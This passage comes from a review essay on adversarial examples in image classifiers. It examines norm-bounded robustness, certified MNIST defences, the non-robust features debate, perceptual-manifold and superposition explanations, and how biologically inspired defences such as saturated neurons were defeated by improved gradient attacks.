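To find out how much this matters for real models, the team wrote a program that takes a test digit and finds the closest training picture of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. In the version that limits the number of changed pixels, the program then copies groups of the differing pixels from that picture into the test digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if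 at least 70% agreed on a new label.

When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program changed the label people gave to 37% of the digits, and the hand-made changes did so for 88%. With a limit of 0.3, the figures were 21% for the program and 26% for the hand-made changes.

The most striking result concerns a certified defence that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. Their proof guarantees that, for 87% of the MNIST test pictures, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel makes the model give a label other than the original. On the program's hundred pictures, the model returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made pictures it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees a constant answer across a region in which people see more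 than one digit. The certified share of test pictures is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy only if the original label stays correct throughout the certified region.

Other defended models had the same weakness, and an ordinary network had less of it. The table shows how well each model agreed with people on pictures that the attacks had successfully relabelled.

| Model | Few pixels changed | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
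|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Network adversarially trained with a budget of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, which compares a digit with learned models of each class | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The adversarially trained network was only meant to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, so only the middle column is a fair test of it. The percentages are also based on few pictures. Still, Binary-ABS had a reported robust accuracy of 60% at a budget of 0.4, and people disagreed with it on 92% of the pictures in the last column.

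Researchers usually allow much smaller changes to photographs. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, while a budget of 0.4 is 102/255, nearly thirteen times as large. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand large changes. They expect the same problem on other datasets once models become robust enough, and they cite some early signs of it. In one experiment by other researchers, a change of 16/255 could make a cat look like a printed shower curtain. In another, changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 pictures. These changes are only about two to three times the usual budget.

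A cautious budget doesn't entirely remove the problem. MNIST models trained with a budget of 0.2 did worse than an undefended network on invariance attacks of 0.3 and above, and even training with budgets below 0.1 did some harm. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training brought models closer to people's judgements, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

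### Why researchers keep the norm bound

The broadest definition of an adversarial example covers any input that an attacker has made so that the model's answer differs from the one people would give. This definition needs no norm. Tramèr and colleagues accept it as the real goal but note that researchers have found it hard to work with, because applying it means asking people. A gradient attack may try thousands of versions of a picture before it finds one that works, which is too many for people to judge.

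A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is out of reach. A perfect distance would always place pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels. A program could then store one labelled example of each class and give any new picture the label of the nearest example, and it would never disagree with people. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. Their standard for a distance is very demanding, so the result doesn't rule out distances that are merely better than a norm.

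The main reason empirical researchers give for keeping norm bounds is that robustness within them can be measured. If the budget is small enough that people never change their label, everyone can agree that a model that changes its label within that budget has failed. Two laboratories can run the same attack and compare figures, and an outsider can catch a false claim. With a standard that nobody can measure, researchers can't make these checks or tell whether this year's models are better than last year's. Many plausible defences have turned out to be broken, so this is a serious objection to giving up the norm before there is something to replace it.

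The reply is convincing if the norm bound is treated as a minimum requirement. But it assumes that meeting this requirement does no harm elsewhere, and on MNIST it did cause harm. Tramèr and colleagues call for choosing budgets more carefully. They also suggest that pursuing norm-bounded robustness "may be inherently futile" as a route to resisting every kind of adversarial example, but their experiments on one dataset of digits don't support so strong a conclusion.

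### Attackers who ignore the budget

The argument about scope is that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that most papers on defences studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow had introduced the fast gradient sign method. The group proposed sorting attackers by what they could do and what they needed to achieve. Some must make a change nobody can detect. Others only have to preserve the content, and many can submit any input they like. Somebody uploading a pirated film, for example, needs it to remain watchable, but viewers will put up with a coloured border.

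Borji adds that often nobody is watching. A company that verifies millions of faces automatically can't have an employee check each picture for tampering without defeating the purpose of automation. An attacker can also make a network classify a banana as a toaster by placing a visible sticker beside it. Borji would therefore count any change that preserves the true label, including rotation, blur and rescaling. This broader definition is meant to make the problem harder, so that it rules out more kinds of model.

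Borji illustrates what the small budget leaves out with a psychometric function, a curve that psychologists use to relate a stimulus to people's responses. Here the curve plots accuracy against the size of the change. Accuracy starts high, then falls in a reversed S as the change grows. A test with a budget of 8/255 covers only the far left of the curve, where people can barely see the change. If one model did slightly better there but collapsed just beyond it, a leaderboard would still rank it above a model that held up under much larger changes.

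These curves are hypothetical, but sudden collapses do happen. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an MNIST model trained against changes of up to 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. Similarly, Borji says that networks learn to handle the kinds of random noise they saw in training but fail on other kinds, even similar ones.

Empirical researchers can draw the whole curve by running the same attack at twenty budgets instead of one. That would show how a model performs under larger changes of the same kind, but not under different kinds. Rotation is measured in degrees and blur in pixels, and an attacker may combine them. Borji labels the horizontal axis θ without saying how to measure θ for a mixture, so the wider definition has the same difficulty as before.

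The complaint is also about incentives. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) warn in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that rankings reward small, quick gains and discourage fundamental rethinking, because a new kind of model usually scores worse at first. They are writing about vision science and computer vision generally, but the warning applies well to robustness, where researchers have tuned adversarial training for years and any unfamiliar design must compete with it from the start.

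Two projects tried to allow a wider range of attacks and still produce results that others could check. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no perturbation budget. Defenders submit a model that tells birds from bicycles and may decline to answer when unsure. Attackers may submit any picture that people agree is unambiguously a bird or a bicycle, and they win if the model gives the wrong label with high confidence. People judge only the finished attack, which takes far less work than consulting them at every step. The drawback is that a defence loses if it makes even one confident mistake. A model with one weakness gets the same result as a model with thousands, so the contest is better at exposing failure than at recording gradual improvement.

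Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, kept the budget but changed the ruler. They pass both pictures through an image network and compare how strongly its neurons respond:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

where φ(x) is the list of responses from several layers, suitably scaled. In a study with human participants, this distance corresponded well to whether people noticed a change. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained classifiers on adversarial examples within a budget measured this way. They tested them against five kinds of attack that the training had not used: the usual L2 and L∞ changes, spatial distortion, recolouring, and changes made in the format that JPEG files use. Counting a picture as correct only if the model withstood all five, their accuracy was more than double that of the next best model.

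This is good evidence for the argument about scope and for the usefulness of a perceptual measure, but it has limits. The measure is itself a neural network, so an attacker may be able to find pictures that look very different to people but have nearly identical representations in φ. Five kinds of attack are also a small sample of what an unrestricted attacker could try. Still, Laidlaw and colleagues tested a defense based on human perception against attacks it had not been trained on, which is the sort of evidence empirical researchers ask for.

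### What human vision proves

People are both accurate and robust, so Borji suspects that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness may only apply to current networks. Researchers have searched widely for better designs, sometimes automatically, but nearly always among networks built from the same components.

This works as an argument against despair, but it is less useful as evidence that people would pass the test that networks fail. Elsayed and colleagues, whom Borji quotes, observed that if adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, it would be impossible by definition to make one for a person. People also pass partly because researchers take human judgement as the correct answer. If a change makes people see a dog instead of a cat, the correct label changes too, so the change no longer counts as an attack.

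Borji also considers the objection that optical illusions fool people, and replies that illusions take skill and effort to make, while a single step along the gradient is enough to fool many networks. That is true, but the comparison is uneven because a white-box attacker can use the network's gradient, while someone designing an illusion has no such access to the viewer's brain. How people would fare against an equally well-informed attacker is an open question, so their apparent robustness is weaker evidence than it seems.

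Even if human vision is as robust as it seems, that doesn't show why it is robust. Borji's candidates include feedback connections, eye movements, and attending to one object at a time. The cause could equally be years of handling solid objects, or several of these factors together.

### Shape and texture

Many researchers believe the missing ingredient is shape. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes a well-known experiment by Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and colleagues. They made hundreds of pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin. People almost always went by shape and answered "cat", while four image classifiers tended to go by texture and answer "elephant".

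Borji connects this to adversarial examples. Far more of an object's pixels belong to its surface than to its edge, so a network that processes a picture in small patches learns mostly about texture. A small adversarial change disturbs the texture but leaves the edges almost intact. On this account, people find the network's mistake bizarre because they rely on the edges. Borji suggests building and testing models on sketches, which have little texture.

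Newer work confirms that networks handle shape differently from people. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published the largest comparison in the journal *iScience*, on 17 September 2026 according to Voss's *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (2026). Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that they tested people and more than 200 networks of many designs on 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some pictures were black silhouettes, and others showed only a patch of texture, such as fur. In a third kind, many small copies of an object filled the frame, which preserved its inner details but destroyed its overall outline.

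No network reproduced the human pattern in every condition. When recognition depended on the silhouette alone, the networks consistently did worse than people. Some of their errors were odd. Spektrum's *Maschinelles Sehen* mentions altered pictures that networks mistook for crossword puzzles.

The study is broad enough that the gap is hard to blame on one family of networks, but its explanation for the gap is less settled. Voss writes that the paper describes the gap as structural rather than a matter of data or scale, but also that its leading hypothesis is that training on large collections of photographs teaches networks to associate textures with labels. If so, different training data might close much of the gap without a new kind of network.

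*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) evaluated networks that had learned from sequences of views of a scene, together with information about how the viewer was moving. These networks matched human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape, which the paper describes as a first. The task was different from naming a silhouette, so the two results don't contradict each other. But the result is some evidence against the idea that neural networks as such can't perceive shape.

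Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that ordinary networks, trained only to recognise objects in photographs, also became sensitive to many of the shape features that matter to people. The networks classified about 40% of silhouettes correctly, far more than they could have using texture alone. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* reconciles these results with the failures by distinguishing local from global shape. Networks can use a short stretch of outline, like the curve of an ear, but seem unable to use the overall arrangement of the shape.

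It is therefore too simple to say that people see shapes and networks see textures. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested five leading networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, with the outline as the only clue to the object's shape. The networks' answers matched the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, a slight lean towards shape. People asked to name the shape did so correctly in 87% of trials, and people asked to name the texture did so in 56%. The tasks differed because people were told which cue to use and the networks were not, but people's score on shape alone was still higher than the networks' score on both cues together. The networks had general difficulty with the pictures more than a preference for texture, and they had much more difficulty with shape than people did.

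Researchers can measure this difficulty without a panel of judges. *ShapeY* (Nam, Rios and Mel, 2026) presents a test built from 68,200 greyscale images of 200 three-dimensional objects seen from different viewpoints. The test is one answer to the objection that a standard based on human perception can't show progress. But it measures how well a system recognises shape when nobody is attacking it, so a high score would not reveal how the system behaves under the worst change an attacker could find.

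The same gap weakens the diagnosis as a whole. Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish between a network as a tool, which only has to do its job, and a network as a scientific model of human vision. They judge networks to be "promising—but not yet adequate" as scientific models. A tool isn't defective just because it is unlike people, and a network might use shape poorly and be easy to attack for two unrelated reasons. The silhouette experiments don't show whether the two weaknesses are related, because they compare how people and networks recognise objects and include no attacker. Testing for a link would require making a network rely more on shape, keeping everything else the same, and then attacking it. An attacker who can follow the gradient can target whatever the network relies on, including outlines.

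## Do explanations of adversarial examples make predictions that hold?

Several explanations of adversarial examples predict what an attacker will find, and researchers have been testing these predictions since 2019. A successful prediction can support an explanation even if no one has yet used that explanation to build a defence.

### Features that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that do predict the label but are too faint for people to notice. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards only accuracy. An attacker can reverse a faint pattern with a small change to the image, which gives the network good evidence for the wrong label while the image looks the same to a person.

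In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Take two classes, with y = +1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs. The feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if it stays positive on average after an attacker has done the worst possible to each picture:

E [ min_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose a faint texture averages +0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, which makes it useful for telling them apart. It is not robust if an attacker can shift it by 0.5 within the perturbation budget, because the average for cats then falls to −0.2 and the texture becomes evidence for "dog".

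If this explanation is right, removing the non-robust features from the training pictures should produce a fairly robust network without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10:

1. Train one network adversarially.
2. For each training picture, pick another training picture at random. Alter it until the robust network's last internal layer responds to it as it does to the original.
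3. Give the altered picture the original's label.
4. Train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, and test it on the normal test set.

The altered pictures contain the features the robust network uses. Everything else in them comes from a randomly chosen picture, so it doesn't predict the label. As a control, the team rebuilt the pictures using an ordinary network instead.

| How the network was trained | Unaltered pictures | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
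|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The budgets limit the Euclidean length of the change. A budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a picture, changes each pixel value by about 2/255. The prediction held, though the new network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and also tried a different loss, but AutoAttack came out a year later, and a stronger attack might lower the figures.

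### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues' other experiment is harder to explain away than this one, where a sceptic could say that the new network inherited its robustness from the old one. They used PGD to change each training picture slightly until an ordinary network gave it the next label in the list of classes, so that the network called cats "deer", dogs "frog" and birds "cat". They then trained a new network on the changed pictures with these mistaken answers recorded as the correct labels, so every label in the training set looks wrong to a person.

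They then tested the new network on ordinary photographs with their true labels, and it got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. On a simplified version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figure was 64.4%.

This test is decisive because the rival explanations predict opposite results. If adversarial changes exploit quirks of one particular network, the new network can learn only from what people can see, all of which goes with the wrong label. It should then call cats "deer" and score close to zero. If a change towards "cat" instead adds faint patterns that real cats also have, the new network can learn those patterns from altered birds and use them to recognise real cats, although it has never seen a cat labelled "cat". The accuracy of 43.7% is very hard to get unless the changes add such patterns.

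The explanation also accounts for transfer, where an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, because networks trained on similar data should pick up similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

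### Bugs as well as features

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. Some objections concerned a variant of the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random. Accuracy was higher in this variant (63.3% on CIFAR-10), but random labels make visible features uninformative rather than misleading, so an attack could add faint traces of its target class's visible features and a network could learn from them. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the point and replied that they had designed the cat-to-deer version to rule out such learning, since its visible features count against the right answer.

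The same version also addresses a more technical objection. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh built a feature that meets the formal definition by mixing a robust, useful signal with a fragile, useless one. Attacking this feature would flip only the useless part, so a network trained on the relabelled pictures would fail on normal ones. The networks in the experiment did not fail, and Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their experiments support a stronger claim than their definitions express.

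Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was just copying the old one through its answers. Engstrom and colleagues gave a reply that seems right. They said the effect also appears when the two networks have different designs, so the new network can't be copying weights. They added that if it copies features, those features must be useful, or it would do badly on real photographs.

The most important comment came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He attacked one network while using ten others, trained separately on the same data, to hold the picture in place. Each step lowers the sum

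L(f, x, wrong label) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, right label),

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the other ten. The result fools f but not the rest. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Also fools a newly trained network | After training on relabelled pictures: gives the true label | Gives the next label in the list, as in training |
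|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned to call cats "deer", as expected if the changes to the images carry no information. So an attacker can exploit a network's own quirks as well as fragile features.

The row for standard PGD also qualifies the original finding. Engstrom and colleagues wrote that networks trained on the relabelled pictures relied more on the faint features than on the visible ones. In this replication, the networks relied more on the visible features, by 40.4% to 23.7%. A version that limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation gave the opposite result, with 33.2% for the faint features and 27.3% for the visible ones. Networks can learn the faint features, but whether they rely more on those than on the visible ones seems to depend on the attack.

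Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features in the data. Each picture is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 such pictures until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test picture. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so in this task memorising the wrong labels caused the weakness.

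Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that fixing bugs would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, not that all such examples come from useful features. They added that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer between models, and that models trained on them do not generalize to ordinary test images, as their account of transfer predicts.

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks commented that none of this is special to adversarial examples, because models rely on superficial patterns and fail when the patterns change. They cited a network that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet from pictures filtered so heavily that people see plain grey. They also pointed out that adversarial training can reduce one weakness and create another, since it lowered accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small bounded changes are only a small part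 of what models should withstand, and took the grey pictures as further support for their own view.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether the faint features are artifacts or real aspects of the world that people are too limited to perceive. If they are real, a network that resembles people has to give up some true information, which would help explain why robust models are less accurate on unaltered pictures.

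### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a newer explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, based on how much of the space of possible pictures a network assigns to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all pictures it calls "cat" with more than 90% confidence. They argue that this set extends in so many directions that every picture, including every picture of a dog, lies close to it. Stanislav Fort also co-designed the network with jittered, multi-resolution inputs described earlier.

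To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence in "cat" passes 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along perpendicular directions, the participation ratio is

d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

If the variance is equal in three directions and zero elsewhere, d = 3. If the variances in those directions are 8, 1 and 1, d is 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variance is in one direction.

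For a standard CIFAR-10 network with no robustness, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the real photographs of a class, it was about 10, and a measure based on distances between neighbouring pictures gave about 20. The gap was larger on ImageNet, where the figures were over 130,000 out of 150,528 dimensions for the network and about 20 for the photographs. Results were similar for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, even when the text was a string of random letters.

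If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, using robust accuracies from RobustBench, and found a clear negative correlation between robust accuracy and dimension. They saw the same trend on ImageNet. The most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250, roughly 25 times the figure for photographs. Most samples from the 18 networks look like noise to people, but in a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable. Those classes had unusually low ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

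That last result is the most striking, because nobody had trained these networks to produce recognisable pictures from noise. But the correlation is imperfect. One network had 43% robust accuracy even though its ratios ran from 1,397 to 3,016 and none of its samples were recognisable, so a network can evidently become considerably more robust while its manifolds remain very large.

### Does lower dimension cause robustness?

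Salvatore and colleagues go further than the correlation, arguing that nobody can achieve robustness without bringing the dimension down to human levels. They support this with a simplified model in which the manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random among pictures with D values. The expected squared distance from a random picture to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

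where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. For d = 20 this gives about 509, nearly the same as the distance between two random pictures (512). They report that at full dimension the distance falls to about 50.

With the stated radii, between 6 and 30, the formula gives about 11 instead of 50. The derivation replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere, which ignores how far a random picture sticks out past the short axes. The distance to the real ellipsoid is about 52, so the 50 is right and the formula is a poor approximation for these radii. With either value, the model does not explain attacks of the usual size, because the budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of only about 3.

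They also measured distances in the real networks and found, as predicted, that higher-dimensional manifolds lie closer to random pictures. This confirmation is weaker than it seems, because the distance and the dimension are both measured from the same search, which starts at noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. In a fragile network the search stops almost at once, so the samples are still nearly pure noise, which varies in every direction. A million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 131,000 at ImageNet's, very near the reported figures. The standard networks' manifolds do pass close to almost any noise picture, but the short distance and the high dimension are largely the same finding.

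Robust networks are typically only 60 to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, so many real cats fall outside their "cat" manifolds. Dividing all of a network's output scores by a constant greater than 1 would lower its confidence and shrink its manifolds without changing any labels or its robust accuracy. Shrinking the manifolds is therefore not enough by itself to make a network more robust.

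Adversarial training could easily both lower the dimension and raise robustness without the lower dimension contributing to the robustness. Testing this would require reducing the dimension without adversarial examples and then attacking the network. Even for the most robust networks, the manifold's main directions of variation matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance.

The human figure is also uncertain. Salvatore and colleagues searched the whole space of pictures for anything the network would accept, but for people they used only photographs from the dataset. People would also recognise a cat in a line drawing, in false colours, or against static, so the true human figure must be higher than 10 or 20. It is probably still far below 3,060, since people do not see cats in noise, but it could be much closer to the best networks' 250.

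### Geometry of the input space

An older family of theories blames the number of pixels itself. In high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points in a large region can lie close to its edge. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, discuss a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that makes this precise. A picture with n values is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within a mean squared change of γ per value, with probability at least

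1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)).

U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the space of pictures, and the class must fill less than half of that space. With U = 1, CIFAR-10's 3,072 values per picture and changes of 8/255, the probability is above 99.99%.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the theory by shrinking the same photographs to several resolutions. As the theory predicts, larger pictures needed less distortion per value to fool a network. But its assumption was wrong for real classes, which occupy a share of the space that shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, so U grows exponentially and the theory no longer guarantees anything. The prediction held even though the argument for it does not apply to real photographs, and the team leaves open whether the cause lies in the data or in the networks. Any explanation that rests on one successful correlation could be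 wrong in the same way.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures and found, for each, the shortest change that altered the label, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The required distance grew slowly and smoothly, and in the ordinary network the changes were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction. These results support Salvatore and colleagues' general claim that wrong answers surround a photograph on many sides, without relying on noise as a starting point. Adversarial training moved the boundaries further away and made them flatter, which is a problem for the view that linearity causes the weakness.

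### Superposition

Some recent work locates the problem inside the network. A layer with 512 neurons can represent thousands of features if it gives each one a direction and lets the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. It normally works well because few features are active at once. But when the network reads feature j from the layer's activity, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

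which is the feature's own strength aⱼ plus interference from every other active feature i, in proportion to the overlap between their directions v. An attacker can activate many features a little. If 100 of them each overlap with "dog" by 0.05 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the "dog" reading rises by 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small artificial networks that represent 100 features with 20 neurons. When they increased superposition by making the features rarer, the networks became easier to attack. When they trained the networks adversarially, superposition fell. These experiments give causal evidence in both directions, which Salvatore and colleagues' study lacks. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training. They compared versions trained with different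 amounts of it, and the more robust versions appeared, by an indirect measure, to have less superposition. Nobody has a way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network more robust.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made sharper predictions. In artificial networks, they calculated the best attack from the overlaps alone and compared its direction with that of the attack PGD found. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score 0. They also predicted that attacks would transfer between networks with similar overlaps. When they made the overlaps more alike by changing how features occur together in the training data, transfer rose from 5% to 98%. When the network had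 enough room to keep every class separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The superposition explanation fits real image classifiers less well. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, and forced the ten CIFAR-10 classes through a layer of two neurons. The overlaps between classes then predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten neurons, enough for one per class, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have far more room than that and are still easy to fool, so overlap between classes can't be the main cause there. Overlap between features deeper in the network might be, but it is harder to measure. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

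Stevinson and colleagues want more dimensions, by which they mean neurons available to represent a picture, while Salvatore and colleagues want fewer, by which they mean directions in which a picture can vary and keep its label. The two views are compatible, because a network could have plenty of neurons and still accept only a narrow range of pictures as cats.

### What a builder of defences should do

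If Ilyas and colleagues are right, cleaner code and less overfitting will not remove adversarial examples. Developers would have to stop the network from using faint features, which would probably reduce accuracy because those features help it classify inputs correctly. Adversarial training already does this for features that a small change to the input can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that training will have to include human priors, meaning assumptions about which features people use. This conclusion supports the aim of the theory-driven approach but does not favour any particular way of imitating the eye.

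Nakkiran's results suggest the less demanding precaution of checking the training data for wrong labels and stopping training before the network memorises them. The superposition papers suggest giving the network more capacity and reducing the overlap between its features. Stevinson and colleagues found that too much weight decay, a routine technique that keeps weights small, can increase the overlap. Gorton and Lewis warn that reducing superposition has a drawback, because networks use it to fit so many features into so few neurons.

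Salvatore and colleagues want developers to lower the dimension of the perceptual manifold, but they offer no training method for doing so. For now, the participation ratio is more useful as a diagnostic. Developers could compute it for a new defence alongside running AutoAttack. If the defence had high robust accuracy but a ratio near 3,000, that would be a reason to test it with stronger attacks.

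Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the boundaries much more than the network's design did, which counts somewhat against Borji's suspicion that the field needs new kinds of network. However, they compared only two networks from the same family, and a design with feedback connections or eye movements might behave quite differently.

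## Have defences modelled on human vision survived attack?

Researchers have been building defences modelled on human vision since at least 2017, so the theory-driven approach now has a track record. Four of them show the range of outcomes. Better attacks removed nearly all of one defence's apparent robustness and most of another's. A third made networks harder to fool, but the tests that showed its advantage over ordinary networks used far smaller image changes than usual. The fourth is recent, and its designers report testing it only against standard attacks.

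### Saturated neurons

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, started from a difference between artificial and real neurons. An artificial neuron adds up all its weighted inputs, however many there are. A real neuron receives its inputs along branching fibres called dendrites, where parts of the membrane act like switches, so only about 10 to 100 inputs add up this way. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that adversarial examples work because many small contributions add up. If they were right, these switches might protect people from such examples.

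Nayebi and Ganguli trained ordinary artificial neurons to behave more like switches, without copying the dendrites themselves. One common type of artificial neuron converts its total input z to an output between 0 and 1 using the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Their training added a penalty for every neuron whose input fell in the steep part. Most neurons ended up fully on or fully off ("saturated"), where a small change in the input barely affects the output.

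The results on handwritten digits looked excellent. The fast gradient sign method, with changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, reduced an ordinary sigmoid network to 0% accuracy and an adversarially trained one to 81.71%. Under the same attack, the saturated network was 94.43% accurate and a saturated convolutional network 98.45%. Nayebi and Ganguli also ran attacks that took many steps towards a chosen wrong label. In some cases, such as trying to get a 3 classified as a 7, they could not fool the saturated network even after 30 million steps.

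The search, as described, had no cap on the size of the change, so a working attack should eventually have succeeded. In hindsight, the search's failure after 30 million steps was a sign that the attack was faulty.

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, explained the malfunction within weeks. The slope of a sigmoid is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). At an input of 20 the true slope is about 0.000000002, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds σ(20) to exactly 1, so the computed slope is 0. In the saturated network they trained, more than 98% of the computed slopes were exactly zero, and for 97.9% of the pictures every slope was zero. With no slopes to follow, the fast gradient sign method returned those pictures unchanged, and the network went on labelling them correctly.

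Brendel and Bethge solved this by turning down the neurons' gain while computing the slopes. If every input shrinks to a quarter of its size, 20 becomes 5. The neuron's output is still 0.993, but the slope is about 0.007, which a computer can handle easily. They used these slopes to alter the picture and gave it to the original network with its gain restored. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. A similar fix to the attack cut the accuracy of a second saturated network, with a different type of neuron, from 98.0% to 8.4%. Ordinary networks of the two types scored 2.5% and 0.2% under the plain attack, so saturation had given the first no protection and the second very little.

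Brendel and Bethge had no access to the original code and did not test a convolutional network, so they claimed only that Nayebi and Ganguli had not yet ruled out a numerical explanation. That was enough to remove the evidence for the defence. It showed little about dendrites, because every first-layer neuron in a saturated sigmoid network still added up all 784 pixel values, which real dendrites are supposed to prevent.

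### An artificial visual cortex

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, copied a larger part of the visual system and tested the result more carefully. They began with recordings from 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaque monkeys, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Across 30 image networks, those whose internal responses better predicted the activity of these neurons tended to be harder to fool. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

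They then removed the first block of an ordinary network and put a model of V1 in its place. They called the result a VOneNet. Its front end works in three stages:

1. A set of 512 filters responds to stripes in the picture, each filter to its own orientation, width and size. The settings follow measurements from primates, and training never changes them.
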